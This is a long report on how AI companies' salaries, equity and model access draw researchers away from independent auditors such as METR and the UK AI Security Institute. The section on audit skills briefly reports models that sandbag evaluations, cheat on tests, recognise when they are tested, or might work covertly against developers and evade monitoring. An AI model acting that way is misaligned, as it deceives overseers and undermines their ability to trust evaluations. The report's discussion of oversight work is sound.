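# How AI companies' job offers draw qualified people away from independent auditing

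## Who can audit an AI company, and why AI companies want the same people

An audit of an AI company is an outside check on its claims about the safety and security of its models. Here, "AI company" means a developer of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies test their own models, but a company that profits from a release has a conflict of interest in judging whether the release is safe. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

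Demand for auditors is rising, but AI companies also want to hire most of the people who know enough to check their work, usually for much more money than auditing organizations can pay. Auditing jobs can go unfilled as a result, and the people who do fill them may have conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to join a company next year, or who still owns its shares from an earlier job, has a reason to judge it gently.

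An evaluator is any person or body that tests AI models or a company's safety measures. An auditor is an outside evaluator that also checks a company's safety and security claims against a standard and has access to information that the public does not.

### What the work involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an audit should contain. It proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behavior, theft of or tampering with the company's data and models, and wider social effects such as addiction. For each, the auditor verifies the company's claims and then judges its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. This requires access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, the minutes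 of its safety decisions, and its staff. Most outside assessment today falls well short of this because it relies on public information and publicly available products.

Building and running tests is the most visible part of the work. An evaluator typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyzes its responses. Interpreting those responses is the hard part. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions that apply much beyond the setting of the test. Good tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios for its July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that to build a harder cybersecurity test responsibly, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each,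 bidding against foreign governments.

Another skill auditors need is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. The failure may also be "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance that keeps a model below a safety threshold, which Brundage and colleagues list among the things an auditor must guard against. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when someone is testing them.

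Much of the rest is machine-learning engineering. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes the terms in detail. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is to judge whether OpenAI's training gave its models any incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch them if they did. For this, Apollo's staff must read training data, run experiments on partly trained versions of a model and inspect the monitoring systems.

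Finally, a security specialist checks whether an intruder could steal the model or corrupt its training data, and a governance specialist checks who decides on a release, on what evidence, and whether the company follows its own rules. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance (the wider trade of checking whether AI systems deserve trust). The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Hardly anyone has all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor, who is responsible for the conclusions, to bring in subcontractors for narrow tasks.

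AI companies need nearly all of these skills themselves. They run evaluations in-house, repeatedly testing and fixing a model before release. An engineer who can get a model to complete a difficult task in a test can do the same for a paying customer. The overlap is unusually clear in the OpenAI agreements, because the company says that its assessors will use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Anyone who can use those resources well during four months as an outsider could also do so as an employee.

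Competition is probably fiercer for some skills on the list than for others. Brundage and colleagues point out that information security already has an established profession of penetration testers, whom firms pay to break into their systems, and they also name law and accounting firms as possible auditors. No comparable outside profession exists for testing the most capable models or for elicitation. Most people learn those skills by working with such models, which the companies own.

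### How many people can do it

Nobody has an exact count of the people qualified to audit an AI company, because AI evaluators have no certification like the one for chartered accountants. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria for a certificate nor the institutions to award one exist yet. They describe the qualified pool as small and say that it overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies and the evaluators those companies contract.

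CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were turning for help to only a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. METR, one of the most prominent, had 30 employees according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Apollo's team inside OpenAI has six people for four months to assess four claims about one kind of risk. That is about two years of one person's labor if all six work full-time. An audit as broad as the one Brundage and colleagues describe would need many times more labor. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028, though only for catastrophic risks.

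The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who work full-time on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint reported in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risk.

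Glass.ai counted broadly and included fellows on temporary contracts, so not all of the 373 could run an audit, though many engineers outside the safety teams probably could. Even on this low estimate, four companies employ about twelve times as many safety staff as METR has employees in total.

How small the pool of auditors is also depends on whether one counts people who have done the work or people who could learn it. Brundage and colleagues think that many graduate students, postdocs and professors already have much of the technical skill and could quickly become auditors with supplementary training. If that is right, the shortage is more of experience than of talent, and it should ease with time and money. But AI companies can recruit from the same universities.

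### What a company can offer

Salary is the easiest attraction to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical experts in AI companies' European offices at $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000. Policy and legal staff in the same offices earn about $199,000 to $290,000, so auditors also face competition for governance staff. The figures are averages of pay reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. Employees choose whether to report their pay, so the figures are only a fair guide to its scale. METR advertises technical salaries of $200,000 to $340,000, which are closer to the companies' pay than those of any public body in the comparison.

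None of this includes equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that vest once an employee has served long enough to own them. Outside auditors are least able to compete on equity because nonprofits and government offices have no shares to give. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, described researchers who wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Some also feared that their skills would lose value once AI systems could do more of the research. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to take the shares now and consider public service later.

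The bidding for AI researchers in summer 2025 was not typical of ordinary pay, but it suggests that some researchers care about more than money. Meta was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached star researchers in person. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported him saying that some of his employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Figures published that May by the venture firm SignalFire partly support his account. They show that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 64 percent at Meta.

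A nonprofit auditor cannot count on its mission alone to attract staff, because the company whose mission helped it so much in 2025 was an AI company with a reputation for safety. A researcher who wants to make AI less dangerous can choose between METR and Anthropic, and only Anthropic offers equity. Many auditors cannot bring their offers within an order of magnitude of AI companies' offers, and Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that mission and culture weigh more when the gap is smaller than that.

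The work itself also attracts people to AI companies. Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage on the first two. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, and often shared a single connection to it, with a cap on use. Even the assessors whom OpenAI invited inside in November cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee sees a model while it is still in training and can argue for changes to it, while an auditor writes a report and depends on others to act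 on it.

Some people take a company job because they think they can prevent more harm from the inside, and there is a reasonable argument for this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that a badly misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would do its harm during training or internal testing, before public release. If so, a safety researcher inside the company may prevent more harm than one outside, though the insider cannot give the public a reason to believe the company.

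### How oversight loses people

The most obvious loss occurs when an AI company hires an evaluator away. The evaluator's old employer loses a trained person and whatever that person knew about unfinished tests, but it can at least count the departure and ask why the person left.

Other qualified people never apply to auditing organizations. A new PhD who goes straight to an AI company does not appear in any auditor's turnover figures, and an office that keeps all its staff may still have failed to attract the people it most needed. This loss could well be larger than the loss from departures, but it is much harder to measure. The usual signs are vacancies that stay open and teams that stay small.

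A third group is willing to audit but disqualified by an earlier job or a shareholding. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most capable models hold equity in the companies that build them, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. These experts cannot always sell their shares, because many AI companies are private and a former employee may struggle to find a buyer at short notice. Equity that helped a company recruit someone can therefore prevent that person from auditing it, sometimes long after they leave.

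Proposals differ on how strictly to limit auditors' equity in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule, that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. A former OpenAI engineer with OpenAI equity could still evaluate Anthropic under this rule. However, AI companies also invest in one another, so equity in one can carry an indirect stake in another.

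Past employment raises the same problem. The standard remedy is a cooling-off period, a fixed wait before someone may move between an auditor and a company it audits. If a long cooling-off period would leave too few qualified people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

Higher pay helps with the first two losses but not the third. Rules on shares and past jobs protect auditors' judgement but shrink the pool of eligible auditors, and a long cooling-off period may deter young researchers who don't want to rule out a company job.

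### Four ties that threaten independence

Independence, for an auditor, means freedom from financial, career or social ties that could bias its findings. Four such ties matter most.

- A shareholding gives an auditor a personal financial interest in the company's success, and so in a favorable report.
- The hope of a future job gives an auditor a reason not to offend the company that might offer it.
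- Familiarity with colleagues leads an auditor to trust the company's staff, or to share their assumptions, because they are friends or former workmates.
- Dependence on the company for access means that the company can punish an unwelcome finding by letting the auditor see less next time.

A shareholding is the easiest conflict of interest to detect, because an auditor can declare it and a rule can forbid it. An auditor's hope of a job at an AI company leaves no such record. The best evidence on whether that hope biases judgement comes from finance and patent examination, not from AI.

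Familiarity between auditors and company staff is even harder to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who find "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and warn of a monoculture in how both think about risk. The forum essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* places METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in a single "social cluster" of people worried about extinction. But contact with a company's staff also teaches auditors where to look, and Von Arx wants assessors to have more of it because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

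Unlike the other ties, dependence on companies for access affects the whole organization, so no individual can remove it by selling shares or standing aside. Companies let evaluators see their private models voluntarily, Chan told Axios, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing windows and the capped connections to the same cause.

This tie is stronger when the company also pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough to secure independence, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. So few companies build the most capable models that an auditor specializing in them may struggle to stay below that limit.

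## METR: high salaries and still too few researchers

METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, so it can't lose a contract by displeasing one. Donations cover nearly all its costs and now let it advertise salaries of half a million dollars. If low pay were the only thing keeping people out of independent evaluation, METR should have little trouble hiring.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, started the team in 2022 after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that she could not hire enough researchers even though she had raised plenty of money. Business Standard, summarizing the interview, reports that METR has about 35 staff and advertises a top salary of $503,000. A longer summary in Chinese, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), includes her remark that METR would ideally be many times larger but that there are too few qualified people.

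### What METR pays

METR's salary offers have risen considerably. An early advert, apparently from late 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000. An August 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offers $286,000 to $503,000, so its lowest salary is higher than the highest in the earlier advert. Gardhouse and colleagues used an intermediate range, $200,000 to $340,000, in their comparison of employers.

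These figures are for different jobs, so pay rose less steadily than they suggest. In May 2024, METR advertised one post at $209,000 to $555,000, and the top of that range is above the half-million that made headlines two years later. In March 2026 it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a research post, but said in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it would consider paying "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more.

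On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matches pension contributions up to 8 percent of salary. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that its pay is close to AI companies' pay but comes without stock. METR also offered a $21,000 referral bonus in a December 2025 advert, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. Candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office, and METR pays them for the work tests and the trial.

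### More money than people

In November 2025 METR was still appealing to donors. It had three main lines of research: what AI agents can do, how well automated systems can monitor them, and how likely their developers are to lose control of them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each line could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August 2026 it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

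Some of those commitments may cover several years, so the figure is not an annual income, but it is still a large sum for 35 people. If METR paid each of them $503,000, which it surely does not, salaries would come to about $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover them for four years. If METR hired another 35 people at the same salary, the money would cover everyone for two years. Benefits, offices and computing would add to these costs, though AI companies give METR a significant amount of free use of their models.

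Few evaluators have enough money to face the problem Barnes describes at METR, which has too few researchers despite offering high salaries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money," and asked who would pay for outside evaluators to do their work. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

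Her complaint is hard to reconcile with what METR had told its donors a few weeks earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes a good season of hiring to "strong interest from candidates." METR had recruited researchers from top PhD programs, given permanent jobs to its best infrastructure contractors and found an experienced chief operating officer.

Both accounts can be true. An organization may receive many applications and still find few people who could lead an evaluation without close supervision, and hiring a new PhD does not immediately fill that gap. METR is growing slowly, from 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, to about 35 in August. Barnes was comparing that growth with an organization several times larger. Both sources may also be slanted, since a progress report is meant to please donors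 and an interview about unfilled half-million-dollar jobs helps advertise them.

The shortage seems to limit METR's research. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that it restricts how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be glad to see the field grow tenfold. METR has since taken on more work. In October it placed six researchers, equal to about a sixth of its August staff, inside Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It also agreed to run two assessments at OpenAI in November, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

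### Two offers compared

An invented example shows how much Painter's point about stock matters. Suppose an evaluator offers a researcher $400,000 a year in cash, and an AI company offers the same researcher $350,000 a year in cash plus $1.6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years.

The evaluator's base salary is $50,000 higher. But a quarter of the shares in the company's offer vests each year, and at the price on the day of the grant that quarter is worth $400,000, which brings the offer to $750,000 a year. If the share price triples soon after the grant, each year's shares are worth $1.2 million and the offer rises to $1.55 million a year. Over the four years, the evaluator would pay $1.6 million and the company $3 million, or $6.2 million if the shares triple.

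| Value of the shares | Company's offer per year | Compared with the evaluator's $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | $350,000 | $50,000 less |
| One-eighth of the grant value | $400,000 | Equal |
| Half the grant value | $550,000 | $150,000 more |
| The grant value | $750,000 | $350,000 more |
| Three times the grant value | $1,550,000 | $1,150,000 more |

A careful person would value the shares at less than their full price. The shares could fall in value, and the researcher's salary depends on the same company, so in a bad year the researcher could lose both their job and most of their savings. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell, and the researcher can't use them to pay a mortgage until they do. Someone with children or debts might reasonably value $400,000 in shares at $200,000.

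Even then the company's offer is $150,000 a year better. The two offers would be equal only if the researcher valued the shares at an eighth of their price on the day of the grant. Few people who believe in a company's prospects enough to consider working there will be that pessimistic. Matching base pay removes one reason to refuse a job at METR, but most of the difference in total pay remains.

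The gap is wider for someone who already works at the company. If the researcher accepted its offer two years ago and the shares have since tripled, the unvested half of the original grant is now worth $2.4 million. Leaving for the evaluator means giving that up. A company's rising value therefore makes its experienced staff, the people an evaluator most needs, harder to recruit.

However, the same researcher now owns $2.4 million of vested shares, before tax. For some people that will be enough, and they may be happy with a $400,000 salary for work they think is more important. A nonprofit's best chance of recruiting senior people from AI companies may well be to find those who have already made their money. Those recruits would then have to decide what to do with their shares. Barnes has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimize real or perceived conflicts of interest with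 METR's work.

The example also makes it less clear that METR is short of people rather than money. METR has more money than suitable candidates at its present salaries. Matching the companies' equity might attract more candidates, but METR's money would run out much sooner. Twenty new researchers at $750,000 a year would cost $60 million over four years, most of the $71 million METR raised. If METR paid its existing 35 people the same, to be fair to them, their salaries alone would use up the $71 million in less than three years. METR could not afford to match $1.55 million for more than a handful of people.

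METR may have good reasons not to pay more. Donors might object to paying a nonprofit's staff like executives, and very high pay could attract people who care little about the work and would leave for the next better offer. But part of the talent shortage Barnes describes exists because METR can't or won't pay more. The rest is probably a real lack of qualified people, since few have run a serious evaluation of a leading model and higher salaries can't quickly increase their number.

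### What else the companies offer

Researchers who don't care much about equity may still want to join AI companies for access to their models. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, suggests that this access may tempt outside experts even more than money does.

METR can offer researchers better access to AI companies' models than it could a few years ago. For a report it published in May 2026 on the risk of AI agents running without their developers' permission, it used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how each company uses them. Probably no employee of one of these companies sees as much of the other three. A curious researcher might find that more attractive than a job at one company, although METR's access depends on the companies' continued consent and is less secure than an employee's.

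Painter thinks regulation would help. He told Business Insider that if the rules for outside oversight were clear, more employees of AI companies might be willing to join METR despite the lack of stock, and the field could grow very quickly. This is plausible, because someone who leaves a company for METR now gives up equity to write reports that the company may ignore. A legal requirement for audits would give the same work more force and make the job more likely to exist in five years. Painter has an interest in the prediction, though, since a bill under discussion in Washington would require outside audits of large AI developers, and METR could be one of the auditors.

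Some employees of the AI companies share METR's worries. 金融界 mentions an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. METR would nearly double in size if one in 40 of them joined. But they would have to give up any unvested shares to do so, which is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

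### People who have moved

A few people have left AI companies for independent research. Barnes told Business Insider that she left OpenAI because her time there had convinced her that the industry needed a research body independent of the companies. Tom Cunningham, a senior economist and most recently a data scientist at OpenAI, joined METR in autumn 2025 to research capabilities.

Josh Engels followed a similar path from Google DeepMind. *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, still listed him on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team in August 2026. By late November, METR listed him among its technical staff. At DeepMind he worked on stress-testing alignment (looking for failures in methods for making models pursue the right goals) and on ways to control and monitor models. METR studies much the same things from outside, so he could probably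 start work there with little retraining. But METR also assesses Google's models, and a recruit from DeepMind will know some of the people whose work it examines.

METR has lost people too. *Engineering lead*, an early METR job advert, introduced Daniel Ziegler as the organization's research lead. Barnes later named him among the experienced safety researchers at Anthropic. Losing a research lead must have hurt such a small organization, but one departure cannot show how much equity contributed to it. Not all of METR's former staff go to AI companies. Sydney Von Arx, who used to work at METR, is now at Nightingale and so still works in outside oversight.

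These cases are too few to calculate a turnover rate in either direction, but they show that the companies' higher pay is not decisive for everyone.

### Whether METR takes people from other safety work

METR competes for staff with nonprofits and universities as well as with AI companies, and it can outbid most of them. Some people in AI safety have complained that it hires too much of the field's talent. Barnes replied online that only two or three of METR's staff at the time had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

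A critic replied by naming 14 past and present members of METR, including Barnes, and said they had all been involved in AI safety for years and would probably be working on something related if METR did not exist. Barnes went through the list and said that one had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another had come partway through a doctorate in computer science, and others had worked on policy or grantmaking. She accepted several of the names, added one that the critic had missed, and conceded that her first wording had overstated the case. A generous reading of her answers gives five or six people rather than two or three.

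She then compared METR with Anthropic, where she could name 30 people who had done technical safety work elsewhere, most of them for several years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another critic agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but had never meant to count only technical researchers. This critic thought that AI safety gains more from people who can start organizations, manage them or explain the problem to the public, and that only the companies have hired more of the field's people than METR and Apollo Research.

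Barnes has the stronger argument about technical researchers, because Anthropic employs far more of them than METR ever has. The point about founders and managers is harder to dismiss. METR's hires in spring 2026 give it some support, since they included a former nonprofit founder and the new chief operating officer. Whether hiring them was a loss to the field depends on what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can measure.

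Barnes's hesitation to recruit from other safety organizations may also help explain why METR finds hiring so difficult. Such hesitation excludes many people who are both qualified and willing, so an evaluator has to rely more on new graduates, who need training, and on employees of AI companies, who have the most to give up.

### Who pays the salaries

A nonprofit needs rich donors to pay its researchers nearly as much as AI companies do, and many recent fortunes have come from AI. An evaluator could refuse all payments from AI companies and still depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with those companies' share prices.

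METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees," according to its *Why donate?*. AVERI does take gifts from employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder quotes Brundage describing these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He has a point, since an employee who funds stricter audits of their employer is unlikely to press for a lenient one. But the same employee may own a good deal of equity in the company, and readers of a favorable report can't know which motive was stronger. METR's stricter rule avoids this uncertainty, but it also turns away some of the people who understand its work best.

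As METR words it, the rule mentions only employees, not investors in AI companies or former employees who have kept their shares. People in either group could have as much money at stake as a current employee.

METR names many of its donors. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave METR its first large institutional grant. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute also contributes, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of METR's income. Some of the money comes through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from many people.

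This list shows that METR does not depend on a single kind of donor, but it doesn't show how much of the money comes from people with a stake in AI companies. METR gives no amounts, and the name of a pooled fund does not identify the people who paid into it. A donor who gave $20 million would look the same on the list as one who gave $20,000, although only the first could seriously damage METR by withdrawing.

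METR could disclose more about its funding. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, publishes the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists, for instance, $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can judge how far Epoch depends on one source. Publishing similar figures would take METR little effort, though some donors might prefer not to be named. METR could also ask its largest donors to declare any holdings in the companies it evaluates, as Brundage and colleagues would ask auditors to declare any shares they own.

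## The UK AI Security Institute: government testing with special pay

The UK AI Security Institute has about three times as many staff as METR but pays its researchers much less. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so civil service rules limit whom it can hire, how quickly and at what salary. It has recruited technical staff largely by negotiating exceptions to those rules.

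Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Its staff test leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone hack a network or make a biological weapon. They cannot compel a company to share a model, and they don't learn how companies train their models, so their work is narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues describe.

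The UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Mint reported in September 2026 that the institute's annual budget was about £66 million, or nearly $90 million. The American government's equivalent gets about an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

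### How the special pay works

The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert, *Expression of Interest*, gives the full pay scale for technical staff. Each salary consists of base pay plus a "technical allowance" worth roughly 60 to 100 percent of the base. The allowance is ordinary pay, despite its civil service name. The scale is outside the framework the civil service uses for its other digital and data specialists.

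| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

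The institute contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to the pension and nothing on the allowance. If it applied the same rate to the whole of a level 7 salary, it would contribute about £42,000 a year, nearly twice what it does now.

Only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000). That amount is well below the lowest salary in METR's August 2026 advert. In their 2026 comparison, Gardhouse and colleagues put the institute's base pay for senior technical staff at $126,000 to $175,000. Their figure must include the allowance, because the highest base salary without it is only about $100,000.

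The pay gap with AI companies is even wider for the institute's policy staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that these staff earn $49,000 to $74,000, about a quarter of what the companies' European offices pay for policy and legal work. The institute's senior technical staff earn between two-fifths and half of what the companies pay. Relative to their salaries, the policy staff who study how companies govern themselves therefore have more to gain by leaving than the senior technical staff do.

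Total salaries have not changed since 2024, so after inflation a new recruit at any level now earns less. A 2024 advert by the AI Safety Institute, as the body was then called, offered £85,000 to £135,000 for levels 4 to 6. An April 2025 advert on Jobijoba listed the same totals as the August 2026 scale at every level. The institute has since moved some of the allowance into base salary, which improves pensions.

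The institute could afford to pay well above this ceiling if the government allowed it. If all 100 staff earned £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of the institute's budget. METR, by contrast, would run short of money if it tried to match the companies' equity. Ministers may have good reasons to keep the ceiling, since most other staff in the department get no allowance and some of them would reasonably ask why.

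The institute's leaders are looking for ways around the limit. In mid-2026 they advertised a job working on pay and retention, with a salary of £44,620, less than a third of the top technical salary. The AI Security Institute's advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, calls pay and retention "top priorities" for the director and the chief technical officer. The duties include work on "non-standard reward approaches" and the technical allowance.

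### Quick hiring and short contracts

Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that open competition did not suit the people it wanted to hire, who were used to starting a new job within a week of applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

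The law lets the Commission exempt a post from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission gave the institute "class approvals", which cover a type of role instead of a single appointment. The institute could hire a small number of people for these roles if it gave them technical and behavioral interviews and reported how it used the approvals. The Commission monitored the results, allowed more hires and later extended the method to other public bodies. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, so that outsiders can check for favoritism.

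Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said this arrangement let the institute compete for specialists in demand worldwide. The Commission has an interest in presenting its own scheme as a success, and it does not say in its account how many people the institute hired this way or how long they stayed.

These exceptions make hiring faster, but they are meant to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so the jobs tend to be temporary. The 2024 advert offered a temporary post, a loan from another part of government or a secondment, for 12 to 24 months. In a secondment, someone works for the institute while keeping a job elsewhere. This suits an academic who wants to return to a university, but anyone seconded from an AI company would have a serious conflict of interest, because they would be testing the products of a past and future employer.

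A more recent advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, calls for recruits to stay at least 24 months and work at least four days a week. Two years is long enough to complete several evaluations, but if all 100 staff left after two years, the institute would have to recruit about 50 people a year, or one a week, to stay the same size. Doubling the average stay would halve that number.

### Reasons to accept less money

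The institute's recruiters emphasize benefits other than pay. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* offers candidates access to several companies' models before release, ample computing power, and research "without product pressure". Staff can publish their work and collaborate with outsiders. The institute also has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this access with the European Union's unclear plans for its own AI office.

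The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Few people his age would have as much responsibility at a large AI company, and this may matter to ambitious researchers as much as the institute's public purpose does.

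The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests a strong sense of public service but also a temporary stay. Someone may sincerely put the public first for two years and then join an AI company for the equity.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the same report. New investors' shares would have diluted his stake, but he may still have forgone a gain of a hundredfold or more, a sacrifice few researchers would make. He told the newspaper that with a mortgage to pay, the decision had not been trivial.

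### Signs of how well it keeps people

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has been effective at bringing technical talent into government despite its lower pay. It has also recruited from the companies it tests, and La Nación's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de Gran Bretaña busca los peligros que acechan* mentions former OpenAI and Google employees among the institute's hires. This is good evidence that the institute can attract people, but it is little evidence of whether they stay.

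Several of its leaders have left their posts. By November 2026 the institute was describing Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September, which the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes to personal circumstances. She remains involved as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so the institute has kept some of her expertise and has not lost her to an AI company.

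Three leadership changes matter in a body of 100 people, because well-known researchers attract others. But these changes don't give a turnover rate or show whether the testers below the leaders are leaving, or where they go.

Exhaustion may threaten the institute's ability to keep staff as much as the companies' offers do. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had gone on sick leave with stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The newspaper's sources blamed both the intense schedule of testing unreleased models and fear of what the technology might do. A former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

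If that is right, the institute's sense of mission helps it recruit people but can also wear them out. Higher pay would not fix this, though more staff might. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have complained of similar strain, so a tester who leaves for one of those companies may face it there too.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a technology investor rather than a tester, made the most controversial move to an AI company by someone connected with the institute. He led the government's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit and helped shape the taskforce that became the institute. He later wrote the government's 2025 plan for AI and advised two prime ministers, Sunak and Keir Starmer. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director of international affairs, as reported in Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford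 Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026).

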